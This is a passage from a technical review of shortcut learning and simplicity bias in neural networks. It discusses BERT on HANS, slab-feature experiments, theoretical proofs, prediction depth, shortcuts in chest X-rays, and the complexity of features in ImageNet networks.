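This shortcut does not require comparing the two sentences, so a network that tends to learn easily computed features should learn it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) trained models on full MNLI pairs and then tested them with the premises removed. BERT scored 35.5%, about what it would get by always choosing the most common label, while an older recurrent model scored 45.2%. This might mean that BERT did not use the give-away words.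 However, BERT was never trained on pairs without a premise, and a model that gave the same answer whenever the premise was missing would score about the same. Pairing each hypothesis with an unrelated premise would be a better test.

### How many layers do overlap and syntax need?

Each layer of BERT, a transformer, has several attention heads that pass information between words and a feedforward network that then processes each word separately. In principle, one layer could match each word of the hypothesis with its copy in the premise, and a second could check whether any word lacks a match. To use word order, the network must also record which words come before others. To use grammar, it must identify which noun belongs to which verb, which may take several more layers when clauses are nested.

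This estimate is plausible, but none of the studies of HANS discussed so far measured how many layers each feature needs. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) came closest in *The Heuristic Core*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and searched for small sets of attention heads and feedforward layers that could reproduce its answers without the rest of the network. Nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in every set they found, including sets that failed HANS completely. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, which a network needs to do to detect overlap.

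If overlap and syntax were rival solutions in separate parts of the network, removing the overlap heads should have made BERT better at HANS. It usually made BERT worse:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Three heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% |

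Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT generalises by adding heads that build on the output of these nine. This is the best evidence that the correct solution takes more successive steps than computing overlap, at least in BERT, because the solution uses the overlap heads' output as its input. We can't tell from this how many more steps it takes.

The same experiments give less support to the idea that the shortcut let BERT use fewer layers. Even the smallest sets of components, which relied on the heuristics, kept all the feedforward layers and some heads as late as layer 10, so they had fewer heads but were not noticeably shallower. When BERT began to generalise during training, the number of components needed to reproduce its answers on HANS, a measure of size rather than running time, rose sharply.

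The timing also fits the ease-of-learning explanation. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off early in training, when the nine heads had already formed, and accuracy on HANS began to rise much later. By the end, BERT classified 86.7% of the swapped pairs correctly without any added counterexamples, more than the best of the 100 runs described above. Those runs lasted only three passes through the data, and many may have stopped before BERT had learned to use word order.

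Other studies used probes to locate where BERT represents grammar. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports broad agreement that grammatical information is most prominent in the middle layers, with one study recovering sentence structure best from layers 6 to 9. Information about word order declines from around layer 4. *Open Sesame* (2019) likewise found that BERT's representations become less positional and more hierarchical in higher layers. But the layer can depend on the sentence. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023), BERT's information about whether the subject is singular or plural stayed at the subject's position until layer 9, unless other words in the sentence also indicated the number.

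These results suggest that grammar becomes available in later layers than word matching, but they come from a twelve-layer network, and a network with fewer layers might represent grammar earlier. The attention heads that mattered most for swapped pairs were in layers 2 to 4, so this part of HANS may depend more on early information about word order than on the grammar in the middle layers.

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, varied the number of layers directly, though in a different task. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a pretrained transformer, to turn statements into questions and active sentences into passive ones. The training sentences fitted both a grammatical rule (move the main auxiliary verb) and a positional rule (move the first auxiliary verb), so they used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. Adding layers increased the use of the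 grammatical rule far more than making the layers wider. In a regression of accuracy on parameter count, the slope was 0.70 for added layers, and 0.13 and 0.25 for two kinds of added width.

This is what we would expect if grammar takes more successive steps than shallow networks can perform. But that would be a limit on what shallow networks can compute, rather than a preference for the faster rule. Depth may also have made grammar easier to learn during pretraining, since Mueller and Linzen compared models pretrained at different depths. To help separate these possibilities, one could equalise how quickly networks of each depth learn the two rules on their own, as suggested earlier for nested features.

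## Networks that ignore an equally predictive but more complex feature

Grammar probably takes more layers to compute than word overlap, and it also takes longer to learn, so the experiments on language inference cannot fully separate these two explanations. Experimenters using artificial data can choose features that differ in complexity but need the same number of layers. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built such data and found that networks relied on the simplest feature alone, even when many other features predicted the label perfectly. They call this extreme simplicity bias.

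### Slabs, digits and the shuffling test

Each example in the artificial data has 50 features, each a number that indicates one of two classes. For a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate along the number line in k intervals, or slabs. A 3-slab feature, for example, has the negative examples in the middle and the positive ones on both sides. The experimenters then rotated the data at random, so every input to the network is a mixture of all 50 features.

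They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece and a k-slab feature needs k − 1, because the classifier's score has to change sign between neighbouring slabs and each straight piece can change sign only once.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled either the simplest feature or all the complex ones across the test examples, so that the shuffled features no longer indicated the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depended on the shuffled features, and if accuracy stays the same, the network ignored them.

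They ran the same test on images that join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In the main version, one class showed a 0 above a car, and the other showed a 1 above a truck. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a network's scores separate the classes. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Simple feature | Complex features | AUC with the simple feature shuffled | AUC with all complex features shuffled |
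|---|---|---|---|
| One linear feature | 49 5-slab features | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab feature | 49 7-slab features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover plain feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks for the slabs, and four standard image classifiers for the joined images. Shuffling the complex features hardly changed the distribution of the networks' scores, so it did not make the networks less confident.

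The networks could learn the complex features. When the experimenters removed the simple slab or linear feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. GoogLeNet, one of the four image classifiers, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. With the simple feature present, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only that feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. Changing the optimiser, the nonlinear function, the scale of the initial weights or the usual forms of regularisation did not change this.

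Predictivity can't explain such a one-sided preference, but the joined images do little to separate the other two explanations. Telling a zero from a one is easier than telling a car from a truck, and it probably also takes fewer layers. (Other researchers have used similar joined images to measure the layer at which a network settles on its answer, which the next section covers.)

### When the simple feature is less reliable

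Shah and colleagues also made the simple, linear feature a worse predictor than the others. They moved 10% of the examples to random positions between −0.1 and 0.1 on that feature, regardless of label. A threshold at zero classifies half of these correctly, so the linear feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The other 49 features were 7-slabs that each predicted the label perfectly.

Networks of six sizes reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new examples, and fell to chance when the experimenters shuffled the noisy feature. These were the best results from a search over 180 combinations of training settings. Without the noisy feature in the data, the networks reached about 100%, so adding it lowered their accuracy by about five points.

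Their accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The noisy feature predicts the wrong label for about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples. The networks had fitted most of these individually, although a single 7-slab rule would have covered them all.

This is a problem for an explanation by description length, at least if we count bits literally. In the compression formula of Marty and colleagues, the noisy feature costs one bit for each of the 10% of labels that it leaves undecided, or 0.1 bits per label on average. A 7-slab rule costs nothing per label but has to specify six thresholds instead of one. If each threshold takes 20 bits (an invented figure), the rule is 100 bits longer, and it becomes the better choice after

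100 / 0.1 = 1,000 examples.

The networks had 40,000 and still did not use the 7-slab. The 7-slab may have a far longer description by Marty and colleagues' measure, but in that case the explanation is that it is slow to learn.

Two common remedies also failed. The first is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several independently trained networks and helps when they make different mistakes. With a noisier linear feature of predictivity 0.75, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy, because every network relied on that feature and got the same examples wrong. When all the features were 5-slabs, different networks learned different ones, and an ensemble of ten raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

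Adversarial training, the other remedy, trains a network on inputs that a program has altered slightly to hurt accuracy as much as possible. This should favor networks that use many features, since an attacker would have to change all of them. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab features. A classifier could withstand alterations of up to 0.62 if it used all twenty features, but only up to 0.30 if it used just the 5-slabs. The networks learned to withstand alterations of up to 0.25 using only 5-slabs. Training with alterations of 0.30 or more reduced accuracy to 50%. On the joined images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to at least 98%, but the networks still ignored the photographs.

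### Equal depth and an extreme preference

The comparison of one 5-slab with 49 7-slabs is the most useful for testing the computing-cost explanation, because a single hidden layer can compute either feature. Suppose, for simplicity, that the slabs lie at whole numbers. Let R(x) stand for a rectified linear unit, which returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise. For a 5-slab with slabs at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the function

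f₅(x) = −1 + 2R(x + 2) − 4R(x + 1) + 4R(x) − 4R(x − 1)

takes the values −1, 1, −1, 1 and −1, so its sign gives the class. For a 7-slab with slabs from −3 to 3, the function

f₇(x) = 1 − 2R(x + 3) + 4R(x + 2) − 4R(x + 1) + 4R(x) − 4R(x − 1) + 4R(x − 2)

alternates between 1 and −1 in the same way. Each R is one hidden unit, so a 5-slab takes four hidden units and a 7-slab takes six. All the units work in parallel, and the output adds up their results.

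In this construction, the 5-slab and 7-slab features also have equal serial depth when we count elementary operations instead of layers. Including the constant, the output adds five numbers for the 5-slab and seven for the 7-slab. Adding in pairs takes three successive steps in both cases, and everything before the addition is identical.

The 5-slab has no advantage in size either. Both features run from −1 to 1 with gaps of 0.2 between slabs, and Shah and colleagues set the share of examples in each slab so that the two classes have equal variance.

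A network with one hidden layer of 100 units used only the 5-slab, even though both features take the same number of successive steps to compute in such a network. Serial depth therefore cannot fully explain extreme simplicity bias. It could still contribute elsewhere, including in the experiments with a linear feature, which needs no hidden layer.

The 7-slab needs more computation in total, six units instead of four, which could support the explanation that networks prefer features that take less computation. But the number of units is closer to description length than to speed, and units were not scarce. The networks in the noisy experiment used much of their capacity to fit about 2,000 exceptions one by one, when six units would have been enough for a rule without exceptions.

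The extra units probably also make training harder, since it has to put more thresholds in the right places. Shah and colleagues note that gradient-based methods fail on slab-like features when k is large, although one hidden layer can represent them for any k. So features can become much harder to learn without needing more layers.

Another of their experiments suggests that it matters which feature a network learns first. They trained a network on 7-slabs until it classified perfectly, replaced one of the features it didn't use with a linear one, and continued training. The network came to use the linear feature as well but kept some of its reliance on the 7-slabs. When they averaged its trained weights with random ones before continuing, it ended up relying on the linear feature alone. If the preference depended only on how much computation the final function takes, it should not matter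 where training starts. But training slows down once the loss is low, so the first network may not have had time to switch completely.

### What the proofs assume

Three papers prove that networks with one hidden layer have a simplicity bias under certain conditions. Shah and colleagues study data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many inputs of pure noise. They prove that after a few training steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of at least about √d, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the slab feature barely move from their random starting values.

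The proof also shows why this happens. In each step, the weight that connects a hidden unit to the linear feature changes by about ηv/2, where η is the step size and v the unit's output weight. The weight on the slab changes by about

(ηv / 4) · [Φ((w₁ + w₂)/s) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/s)],

where w₁ and w₂ are the unit's weights on the linear feature and the slab, s is the overall size of its weights on the noise, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If w₂ is zero, the two terms cancel. The positive examples lie equally often on either side of the slab, so they pull the weight in opposite directions. The linear feature wins because it gives training a consistent signal from the start, which has nothing to do with how many steps it takes to compute.

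The theorem requires small initial weights, many inputs and fresh examples at every step. Only the hidden layer learns, and the output weights stay fixed. The network also has no bias terms, the constants normally added to its weighted sums. Without them, it has no direct way to set the threshold that a classifier based on the slab would need, so the theorem is less convincing as an account of ordinary networks.

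*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) covers a broader class of data and includes bias terms. The features are independent of each other within each class. Only one separates the classes linearly, but the others are enough to classify perfectly without it. The paper proves that, if training converges, an infinitely wide network ends up depending only on the linear feature. The relevant measure of simplicity here is the size of the weights, because the proof uses an earlier result that such a network approaches the classifier with the largest margin for a given weight size. The margin is how far the score of the classifier's worst example is on the correct side of zero.

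They also prove a version for networks whose weights hardly change during training, the neural tangent kernel approximation introduced earlier. This version requires the linear feature to be at least seven times as large as each of the others. Size could therefore account for some of the preference, as it did in the experiments with amplified features.

To test their theory on photographs, Morwani and colleagues put a small network with one hidden layer on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the small network's answers depended almost entirely on three directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space. Swapping these three directions between images lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 62.5%, while swapping everything else lowered it only to 91.5%. A second network trained without the three directions was still highly accurate, so the first had left much useful information unused.

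Both sets of theorems require a linear feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop this requirement for networks that start from very small weights. For each possible direction of a hidden unit's weights, they calculate how strongly the unit's output agrees with the labels, averaged over the data. They prove that the units that come to dominate early in training point in the few directions where this agreement (or disagreement) is strongest. The number of these directions does not grow with the number of hidden units.

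Results about the end of training are harder to prove. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a large network keeps the features it found early and loses the rest, but only for data in four tight, symmetric clusters arranged like an "exclusive or". Their proof also assumes that a network with just four hidden units converges in a particular way, which their simulations support.

### Features that are readable before training

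All three sets of proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, a useful predictor of which feature the trained network will use is how easily a linear readout can recover each feature from the untrained network, as Hermann and Lampinen found for colour, shape and texture. Even with random weights, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet contained enough information to identify an object's colour perfectly.

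Their experiment with strings of binary digits gives an idea of how much predictivity a network will give up for a more readable feature. When the easy feature was a poor predictor, a network with several hidden layers relied on the hard one. When the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.8 and the hard one 0.9, the network already relied more on the easy one. The training set had only 256 examples, and with a larger one the switch might have occurred at a different predictivity.

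Readability at initialisation fits the ease-of-learning explanation well, since the output layer can start using a readable feature immediately. But a feature that survives several random layers may also take little computation to extract. Comparing the 5-slab with the 7-slab would be a better test, because both need the same depth. If the 5-slab were easier to read from random hidden units, readability could explain a preference that depth cannot. Shah and colleagues did not measure this.

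Part of the bias may come from the architecture rather than gradient descent. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), work on untrained networks shows that architecture alone can produce a simplicity bias, and rectified linear units seem critical to it. The slab experiments do not fit the claim about rectified linear units, because networks that used the smooth tanh function had the same extreme preference. Newer architectures have the bias too. Paren describes work from 2026 in which transformers had such a strong simplicity bias that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn.

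### Ignored in the answer but present inside

The shuffling test measures what a network's output depends on, but earlier layers may still represent a feature that doesn't affect the output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined this with their own joined images. The top half of each image showed a zero or a one. The bottom half, which always matched the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck.

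When the top digit also matched the label in every training image, the networks got 0% right in the worst group of test images, where the two halves disagreed. Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the other layers fixed and trained a new final layer on images in which the top digit no longer indicated the label. This gave high accuracy in the worst group when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, so the networks had learned to recognise the bottom half but had not used it in their answers. The new final layer worked much less well with cars and trucks. But when the top digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the training images, retraining the final layer brought accuracy close to the best achievable on all three kinds of image.

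They found the same pattern in Waterbirds, where they tested pretrained networks on normal images and on birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy in the worst group:

| Training images | Normal backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
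| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even a network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background recognised birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. Much of this ability probably comes from pretraining on ImageNet, but the networks in the experiment with joined images were not pretrained.

These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who shuffled features and looked only at the output. If the final layer gives a feature no weight, shuffling that feature does not change the output, however clearly earlier layers represent it. In Shah and colleagues' joined images, the digit also always matched the label, and the photographs showed cars and trucks or, in one version, aeroplanes and ships. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise recovered least when cars and trucks stood below a digit that always matched. When the digit explains every training label,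 the network has little error left from which to learn about the photograph. This effect is related to gradient starvation, which a later section covers. Even a few training images whose digit does not match the label seem to be enough to change this.

Other experiments confirm that the ignored feature can be largely missing from a network's internal representation. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on images that each joined a digit to a photograph, using all ten classes of both. A new final layer identified the photograph's class with at most about 45% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. With light regularisation, this accuracy fell by about eight percentage points late in training. Without regularisation it did not fall, but the new layer needed weights about 50 times as large, so the information was still present but very weakly represented.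 In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with binary strings, even nonlinear readouts could barely recover the hard feature when the network did not use it.

Networks can learn more about the photograph if training discourages them from relying on the simpler feature. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds and removed the strongest directions in their weights. Networks from later rounds represented the photograph considerably better in their middle layers than those from early rounds. But in a separate test of how well features transfer to new conditions, combining such networks worked no better than combining networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

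The slab networks may be a more extreme case. They did not use the 7-slabs even though the noisy linear feature left many exceptions to learn from. One possible reason is that a 7-slab feature has the same average value in both classes, so training has no simple signal to start from, whereas cars and trucks differ on average in many pixels. Shah and colleagues did not retrain the final layer of these networks, so the hidden units may still contain some information about the 7-slabs.

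The cases where retraining works are the hardest to reconcile with the explanation that networks use whichever feature takes less computation. If a network's last hidden layer clearly represents the bird, the network has already done nearly all the computation needed to recognise it, so using the background instead doesn't reduce the number of layers it needs.

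## The layer at which a network settles on its answer

If networks prefer features that take few layers to compute, we should be able to predict which feature a network will use by measuring how many layers each one takes. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced a measure called prediction depth that seems well suited to this, and later researchers applied it to shortcuts.

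### Prediction depth

Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the probes at all later layers match the network's final answer. Baldock and colleagues used nearest-neighbour probes, which give an image the most common label among the 30 training images with the most similar activations at that layer. They placed probes at the raw input (layer 0), the output, and the main layers in between.

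Suppose that a network with six layers classifies a photograph as a cat, and that the probes give these (invented) answers:

| Layer | 0 (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's answer | frog | cat | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat |

The last probe whose answer differs from the final one is at layer 3, so the prediction depth is 4. The "cat" at layer 1 doesn't count, because the next two probes give different answers. The definition uses the network's own answer instead of the correct one, so misclassified inputs have a prediction depth too.

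Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four image datasets. In ResNet-18, the average depth at which the network settled on its answer was lowest for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This order matches most people's sense of how hard the tasks are.

Images with a low prediction depth also tended to be easy in other ways. Networks learned them earlier in training, and networks trained on different random subsets of the data agreed about them more often. Their margins were also larger, meaning that the two highest scores were further apart and the image had to change more before the answer changed. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the correlations between depth and these two margins were −0.70 and −0.69.

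### Harmful and benign shortcuts

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to explain why some misleading features damage a classifier and others don't. They call a spurious feature harmful to a network if

Ψ(feature linked to the label) < Ψ(link broken),

where Ψ is the difficulty of predicting the labels in the training data, measured for example by the mean prediction depth. Otherwise the feature is benign. The same feature can be harmful to one network and benign to another. If every even digit has a white patch at the bottom left and every odd digit has one at the bottom right, a network that pools image patches without their positions cannot use this, but a fully connected network can.

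This definition doesn't mention accuracy on new data, so Murali and colleagues had to test whether "harmful" features really do harm. They trained ResNet-18 on joined images similar to those in the previous section. The top half contained the shortcut feature and the bottom half the core feature, and both always matched the label. They then blanked out the top half and measured accuracy on the core alone, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over four runs, with each dataset's mean prediction depth in brackets. (KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters. The version with a patch has a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in one of its two classes.)

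| Shortcut (top half) | Core (bottom half) | Accuracy on the core alone | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% | 0.30 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.30% | 1.08 |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 50.48% | 2.64 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% | 0.66 |
| KMNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% | 20.03 |

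The networks usually relied completely on the shortcut when it had the lower depth, but hardly relied on it when it had the greater depth, even though it predicted every training label.

This is the most direct support for the idea that networks prefer features that are easier to compute. Researchers studying texture and word overlap could only guess how many layers each feature needs, whereas Murali and colleagues measured a depth for each dataset separately and found that it predicted the networks' choice. Predictivity cannot explain the result, because both halves predicted the label perfectly. One weakness is that at least the KMNIST depths seem to come from a different architecture, VGG16, trained on all ten classes.

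The patch is the exception. Murali and colleagues suggest that its depth was so close to that of the MNIST digits that the random starting weights decided which feature a network used. But MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are only slightly further apart (1.7 layers instead of 1.1), and with that pair the networks relied almost completely on the digit. Feature size may matter more. The patch covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels in its half of the image, far fewer than a typical digit, and the experiments on larger features showed that size alone can shift a network's preference. The average for the patch is also very uncertain because it comes from only four runs.

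### Cows, chest X-rays and early warning

Murali and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of cows and birds. In 90% of the training images, cows appeared on grass and birds on water. A ResNet-18 reached 97.2% accuracy in training but only 59.9% on images with the opposite pairing, and many images had a prediction depth of 1. After the researchers balanced the backgrounds in the training data, the depths shifted to later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%.

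Two further experiments used chest X-rays in which an image's source largely predicted its label. In one, the images of COVID-19 patients came from online repositories and those of other patients came from a hospital dataset. In the other, most pneumonia images came from one hospital dataset and most healthy images came from another. Networks with 121 layers settled on their answer for many images within the first four layers. Heatmaps for layer 4 highlighted areas outside the lungs, where neither disease would normally show.

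The most realistic experiment concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays and so predicts the label. A network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both tests. The mean prediction depth was 53.4 for a dataset where every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and 75.3 for one where none did. Patients with a drain may also have had larger collapses, which are easier to see, so the drain may not account for the whole difference.

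Murali and colleagues report that the suspicious peak at low depths appeared within two passes through the training data in all their experiments. For pneumothorax, peaks at layers 4 and 40 appeared after the first pass and then hardly changed, while the number of images that settled at layer 88 kept growing. Prediction depth could therefore be a useful early warning of shortcuts, although a peak in the early layers may also mean that the task is easy. The early peak is weak evidence that networks prefer shortcuts because they take little computation, since the network also learns these shortcuts quickly.

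### The same ranking without counting layers

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) had already drawn much the same distinction using learning speed alone in *Learning from Failure*. They trained networks on images of coloured digits, with colour and digit matching in 99% of them. When the label was the digit, accuracy was 50.3% on test images where colour and digit no longer matched, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the misleading link. When the label was the colour and the digit was the misleading feature, accuracy stayed at 99.97%.

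Nam and colleagues call the misleading feature "malignant" in the first case and "benign" in the second. In their experiments, networks first fitted the images that agreed with a malignant feature. The loss on the exceptions rose at the start of training and fell only when the loss on the other images was near zero. With a benign feature, the two losses fell together. Ease of learning therefore predicts the same asymmetry as depth, at least for colour and digits.

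Murali and colleagues provide further evidence for this in an appendix, where they replaced prediction depth with the uncertainty of a group of linear classifiers. These classifiers have no hidden layers, so the measure does not depend on counting layers, yet it ranked the five datasets in the same order as prediction depth did: KMNIST with patch, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, plain KMNIST and CIFAR-10.

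They also prove, under several assumptions, that if two datasets differ enough in depth, networks of a given kind can extract more information about the labels from the shallower one. This makes depth a reasonable indicator of difficulty in general. But if many kinds of difficulty are correlated, these experiments cannot show which of them determines the network's choice.

### Readable early does not mean used early

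Prediction depth is also a poor measure of how many layers a feature needs, partly because it depends on the probe. When Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of the activations, it separated all the CIFAR-10 training images by category after the first convolution of VGG16. With this probe, nearly every image would have had a very low depth. They chose a nearest-neighbour probe instead, which measures whether images of the same category have already formed clusters.

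The layer where these clusters form seems to depend on how the network is trained as well as on the images. In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer, but with a loss that stops rewarding the network once its answer is right, and with very small steps computed from the whole training set. Together, these changes made the categories form clusters only in the last layers, but neither did so alone. The images and the number of layers were the same, but this network was less accurate (69.5% compared with 87.6%), so the comparison isn't clean.

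A network may not use an answer that a probe can read at an early layer. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 CIFAR-10 images that had low depth when they were in the training set and high depth when they were not. When the network had not trained on these images, a probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time, but the network itself was right only 25% of the time. These are extreme cases, chosen because the later layers were likely to change the answer, but they show that an early probe can be much more accurate than the network's final output.

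Changing how each layer learns is a better way to find out what it contributes. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* describes networks trained in parallel that share some blocks of layers, so that some blocks learn from images with a shortcut and others from images without one. In one experiment, the shortcut was a handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs that almost always matched the label. Training on these images raised a ResNet-18's error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%. When the first three of its six blocks learned from clean images instead, 39% of the extra error disappeared. When only the final layer learned from clean images, 76% disappeared. Most of the extra error therefore came from how the final layer used the features it received, even though a small digit should be detectable in early layers.

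The later layers run anyway, so relying on an early feature saves no computation by itself. By retraining the final layer, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network trained on images of a digit above an item of clothing can learn to recognise the clothing without using it to classify the image.

Even the depth at which natural shortcuts appear in a network is uncertain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) put linear probes on MedCLIP, a network pretrained on X-rays and medical reports. They used the same collection of pneumothorax images as Murali and colleagues, but the patterns they attribute to drains appeared only from block 13 of 16. The two studies used different networks and probes, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that signs of a chest drain don't appear at a fixed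 depth. Pedersen and colleagues also found labelling errors. They inspected five images labelled as having no drain and found drains in three.

### Separating depth from learning speed

If depth determined how much a network relies on a shortcut, networks should rely most on shortcuts that appear in the earliest layers. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, by Boland, Goatman and Tsaftaris, does report a correlation between a shortcut's visual complexity, the depth at which it appears and how much the network relies on it. It also reports that the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, affects shortcut learning.

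A later study is less favourable to depth. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted one of three shortcuts in chest X-rays: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed position, or a small square in a random position. They then trained a ResNet-18 and attached linear probes. Noise made the probes overconfident in the earliest layers, while the squares did so mainly in later ones. The table shows how much the network's detection rate for pneumothorax depended on whether the shortcut agreed with the training pattern, in percentage points:

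| Link between shortcut and label in training | Noise | Square, fixed position | Square, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| 95% | 93.9 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| 85% | 74.5 | 73.5 | 42.3 |
| 75% | 44.5 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| No shortcut in training | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Depth alone does not predict the results. The network relied on the noise and the fixed square about equally, although they appeared at very different depths. Both squares appeared late, but the network relied much more on the fixed one when the link was imperfect, perhaps because a mark that is always in the same place is easier to learn. The comparison with noise is rougher because noise also damages the image, as the last row shows.

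In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) came closer to separating the explanations by controlling which feature a network learned first. Their network received 32 binary digits and reported two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

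When the experimenters trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but it closed only when they also counted every pattern of the four digits as part of the hard feature, not just whether their sum was odd. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the gap arises because networks learn hard features later and can represent them in more ways. Neither reason involves saving steps. However, this network needed both features, so the experiment measured how strongly it represented each one, not which it would use if either were enough.

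A direct test would need two features that require different numbers of layers but are equally easy to learn. One could be a bank of random patterns, as in the digit study by Marty and colleagues, because a single hidden layer can match them. The other could be a photograph of a car or a truck. Both should fill the same area and predict the label perfectly. The experimenters would adjust the number of patterns until networks trained on either feature alone needed about the same number of examples and training steps.

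Researchers could measure the required depth without probes by training networks with different numbers of layers on each feature. (Baldock and colleagues considered a similar definition of prediction depth but noted that it would take a lot of computation.) The researchers would then train deep networks on both features together. A consistent preference for the patterns would support the explanation that networks favor features that take less computation, while the ease-of-learning explanation predicts no consistent preference. Enlarging the bank would provide a second test, because it makes the patterns slower to learn but adds almost no serial depth. If the networks then switched to the photographs, learning speed or description length would be the better explanation.

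## How much computation the features of an ImageNet network need

Most of the experiments so far compare a few features that researchers planted or picked in advance. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, instead extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They scored each feature by how early in the network a linear probe can read it, which let them check whether the features that matter most to the network's answers also become readable after few layers.

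### Scoring a feature by how early it is readable

The features come from the layer just before the output, which represents each image as 2,048 activations, one per unit. A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature has its own combination of units, called a direction. Fel and colleagues searched for 10,000 directions, ten per category, that could be added together in the right amounts to reproduce the activations for any image. A feature's value is the amount of its direction in the image. When they replaced the activations with these reconstructions, the network's answers stayed the same for over 99% of images.

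Every feature is readable at this layer by construction, so Fel and colleagues measure how much earlier each one was readable. They use a measure called usable information, which counts only what a limited kind of decoder can extract. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, is unsuitable because it also counts information that such a decoder cannot extract. For example, an encrypted photograph still contains all the information in the original, because anyone with the key can recover it, but a classifier without the key can use hardly any of it. The layers of a network cannot add information about the image, but they can make that information more usable.

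The decoder here is a linear probe, which predicts a feature's value from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If the feature has a variance of 1, its usable information at a layer is the share of that variance that the probe predicts, from 0 (unreadable) to 1 (perfectly readable). The complexity of a feature z is one minus the average over all n layers:

K(z) = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n,

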